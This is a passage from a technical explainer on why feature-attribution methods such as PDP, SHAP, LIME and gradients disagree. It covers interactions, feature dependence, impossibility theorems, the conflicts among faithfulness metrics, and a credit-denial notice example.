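| Dependent features | Shuffle each background column separately and rerun the conditional explainer. If the gap disappears, dependence caused it. |

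Checking conventions first is best, because explaining probabilities instead of log-odds can create interactions that the interaction check would then detect. The interaction check also needs several inputs, because an interaction can be zero at some of them. For $x_1x_2$ with means of 0, for example, $g_{12}$ is zero whenever either feature is zero.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, give a model in which interactions and dependence affect different features:

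$$F(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4.$$

Here $x_1$ is standard normal, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ is normal with mean $x_3$ and standard deviation 1. At the input $(1, 1, 1, 2)$ the output is 8, and the explainers return:

| Explainer | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Average output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred PDP | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Marginal SHAP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
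| Conditional SHAP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 3.48 | 0 | 8 |

PDP and marginal SHAP disagree only on $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the interaction check gives $g_{12} = 3$. The two versions of SHAP disagree only on $x_3$ and $x_4$, which depend on each other. Each of the three explanations is correct by its own definition.

Herbinger and colleagues prove a general result: if two explainers treat absent features the same way, the difference between them is a weighted sum of interactions. If they treat interactions the same way, the difference comes from the gap between the marginal and conditional distributions. Their definition of disagreement covers only explainers that measure the same kind of influence, so it excludes differences between explainers that report slopes and those that report amounts. It also excludes differences due to estimation noise.

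### Splitting the data until explainers agree

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) show in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* that many explainers disagree because they handle interactions differently. To reduce the disagreement, they fit a decision tree that splits the data into regions where the model is approximately additive, then explain the model separately in each region. According to the paper's code page, PDP and SHAP agree more within these regions. Herbinger and colleagues extend the approach to splits that reduce the influence of dependence.

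Suppose we keep only the rows in their example with $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$. The model is then $3x_1 + 1 + 2x_4$, the two remaining features are independent, and all three explainers return $(3, 0, 0, 2)$ with an average output of 3.

But these numbers measure something different. Marginal SHAP gave $x_3$ a contribution of 1 by comparing the input with all the data. In the region, $x_3$ contributes nothing because it has the same value in every row, and its influence is now part of the average. Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting the tree together with the regional explanations. Without the tree, a reader would think that $x_2$ and $x_3$ did not matter.

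The example is also easy because $x_2$ has only two values, so a single split removes the interaction. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were both uniform on $[-1, 1]$, splitting $x_2$ at 0 would leave a quarter of the interaction's variance. Each further halving would leave a quarter of the remaining variance, but with half as many rows per region.

One can also group features instead of splitting the data. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that explainers scoring groups of features disagree because of interactions between the groups. Putting $x_1$ and $x_2$ in one group would give the pair a contribution of 3 over the whole data set, but it would not show how the two features work together.

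### Agreement is not proof

Two explainers can agree because they share a mistaken assumption. In the running example, gradient times value and MAPLE's slopes times value both give $(1, 1.5)$ if MAPLE's neighbours lie symmetrically around the input. They then agree perfectly on every measure in Krishna and colleagues' list, although they work quite differently. But both attributions for $x_2$ are twice its true term, because both methods treat its effect as a straight line through the origin.

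Adding more explainers that share the suspect assumption would not expose the error. A useful comparison requires an explainer that drops this assumption, as SHAP does here.

Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue in *Regional Explanations* that neither LIME nor local Shapley values reliably detect the features that matter locally, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. If so, agreement between the two most popular local explainers is weak evidence that a feature matters near the input.

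### What one explanation cannot reveal

People often take a positive SHAP value to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a value near zero to mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials that used near-zero Shapley values to infer that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. They prove that such inferences need not be better than guessing.

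Their theorems cover every explainer that is *complete* and *linear*. An explainer is complete if its contributions add up to the output minus the average output. It is linear if, on a model with only main effects, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's own effect. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions.

Suppose a user wants to decide from an explanation whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input. Call a decision rule's *specificity* its chance of being right about a rising model, and its *sensitivity* its chance of being right about a falling one, each for the least favourable model of that type. The main theorem is

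$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the explanation has a better guarantee than chance.

The proof assumes that some background data lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the function's behaviour near the input fixed and change it elsewhere. This changes the function's average, and therefore the SHAP value, so a rising and a falling model can receive the same explanation.

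The running example has such a twin:

$$F(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2^2, \qquad G(x) = 1 + 2x_1 - 0.5x_2.$$

Models $F$ and $G$ both have an average output of 1. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, both return 1.75 and have SHAP values of 1 and −0.25. Raising $x_2$ to 0.6 increases $F$'s output by 0.33 but decreases $G$'s by 0.05.

Both $F$ and $G$ are additive, and so are the counterexamples in the proof. The theorem therefore still applies when a user knows that the model is additive but sees only one explanation. It no longer applies if the user knows that the model is linear, because they can then recover a feature's weight by dividing its SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean (unless that distance is zero).

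For an additive model, explaining many inputs solves this problem. Between two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the SHAP value of feature $j$ changes by exactly $f_j(x'_j) - f_j(x_j)$, so the values trace out the feature's whole effect. They would show a parabola for $F$ and a falling line for $G$. If the model had interactions, the values might not follow a single curve.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports the same reading. In this paper, an explanation is informative if it narrows down which function the model could be more than the prediction alone does. Common explainers are uninformative by this definition when the user assumes little about the model, but they become informative when the user knows that the model is simple or robust.

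Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem does not show how often people would draw wrong conclusions in practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections, then used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, as expected of methods that estimate slopes, but every method was close to guessing on images.

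They recommend querying the model directly for questions like these. To learn what happens if $x_2$ rises to 0.6, one can set it to 0.6 and run the model. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time.

SHAP meets both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from SHAP's output. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem as a proof that no explainer can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

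### The yardsticks disagree too

Faithfulness metrics may not settle a disagreement between explainers, because different metrics test different properties. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight of them into three families. The first tests whether the contributions predict how the output changes, the second whether the output moves when the top features change, and the third whether the top features alone preserve the output.

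They construct a model with four yes/no features, all on, and an output of 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then score three explanations on one metric from each family:

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness: drop when the top two features go (higher is better) | Sufficiency: drop when only the top two stay (lower is better) |
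|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 14 | 19 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 15 | **13** |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | **19** | 14 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first exactly matches the drop in output from removing each single feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1.

Interactions between features allow comprehensiveness and sufficiency to rank explanations differently. On an additive model, the drop from removing the top features is the sum of their contributions (measured from the "off" state), and the drop from keeping only those features is the sum of all the other contributions. The two drops always add up to the same total, so the two metrics must rank explanations identically. In the example, the total would be 20 if the model were additive, but the actual sums are 33, 28 and 33.

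Laberge and Ahmad prove a related result for groups of features. If the groups do not interact, a single explanation is optimal on all faithfulness metrics. This presumably means metrics that remove or replace features, since a metric based on small changes would still score the slopes $(2, 3)$ above the contributions in the running example. Metrics with the same optimum can also differ on which imperfect explanation is better, for instance when one has the right ranking but the wrong sizes and another has nearly the right sizes but the wrong ranking.

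Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness alone is not enough. An explanation has to describe the model accurately, but a list of numbers does not specify what the numbers describe about the model.

### Averaging, choosing or avoiding

One response to disagreement is to average the explanations. Pirie, in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, proposes AGREE, which combines explanations and gives more weight to robust ones. Averaging helps if the explainers estimate the same quantity with independent errors. Otherwise, the average may not measure anything useful. In the running example, averaging the SHAP values and the gradient gives $(1.5, 1.375)$, which is neither a contribution nor a slope. Weighting by robustness does not solve this, since an explanation that never changes is perfectly robust whether or not it is correct.

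*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers part of a model's training objective. If this pushes the model towards a simpler function, its users may benefit. But once training has rewarded agreement between two explainers, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

Choosing an explainer to suit its purpose seems more promising, and Shanklin and colleagues work through a case. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit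 use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Because the notice omits credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check that figure, even if it were wrong.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would then change nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. The explanation's purpose narrows the choice of comparison, though it does not always determine the method, because an applicant who wants to qualify next time learns more from a comparison with someone just above the threshold than from one with an ideal borrower.

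It helps to decide what an explanation is for before seeing the results. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that a dishonest practitioner can pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution, which would make this kind of selection easier to spot.

The third response is to use a model that is additive by design. Its curves are the computation itself, so there is no need to choose between explainers for contributions. This can reduce accuracy, as it did for the additive networks of Agarwal and colleagues on Californian house prices, and it does not make the explanation stable when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete under strong correlation. For example,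 if $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, training runs can differ in which of the two they use. A faithful ranking then has to change between runs, while a stable one has to misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features tied.
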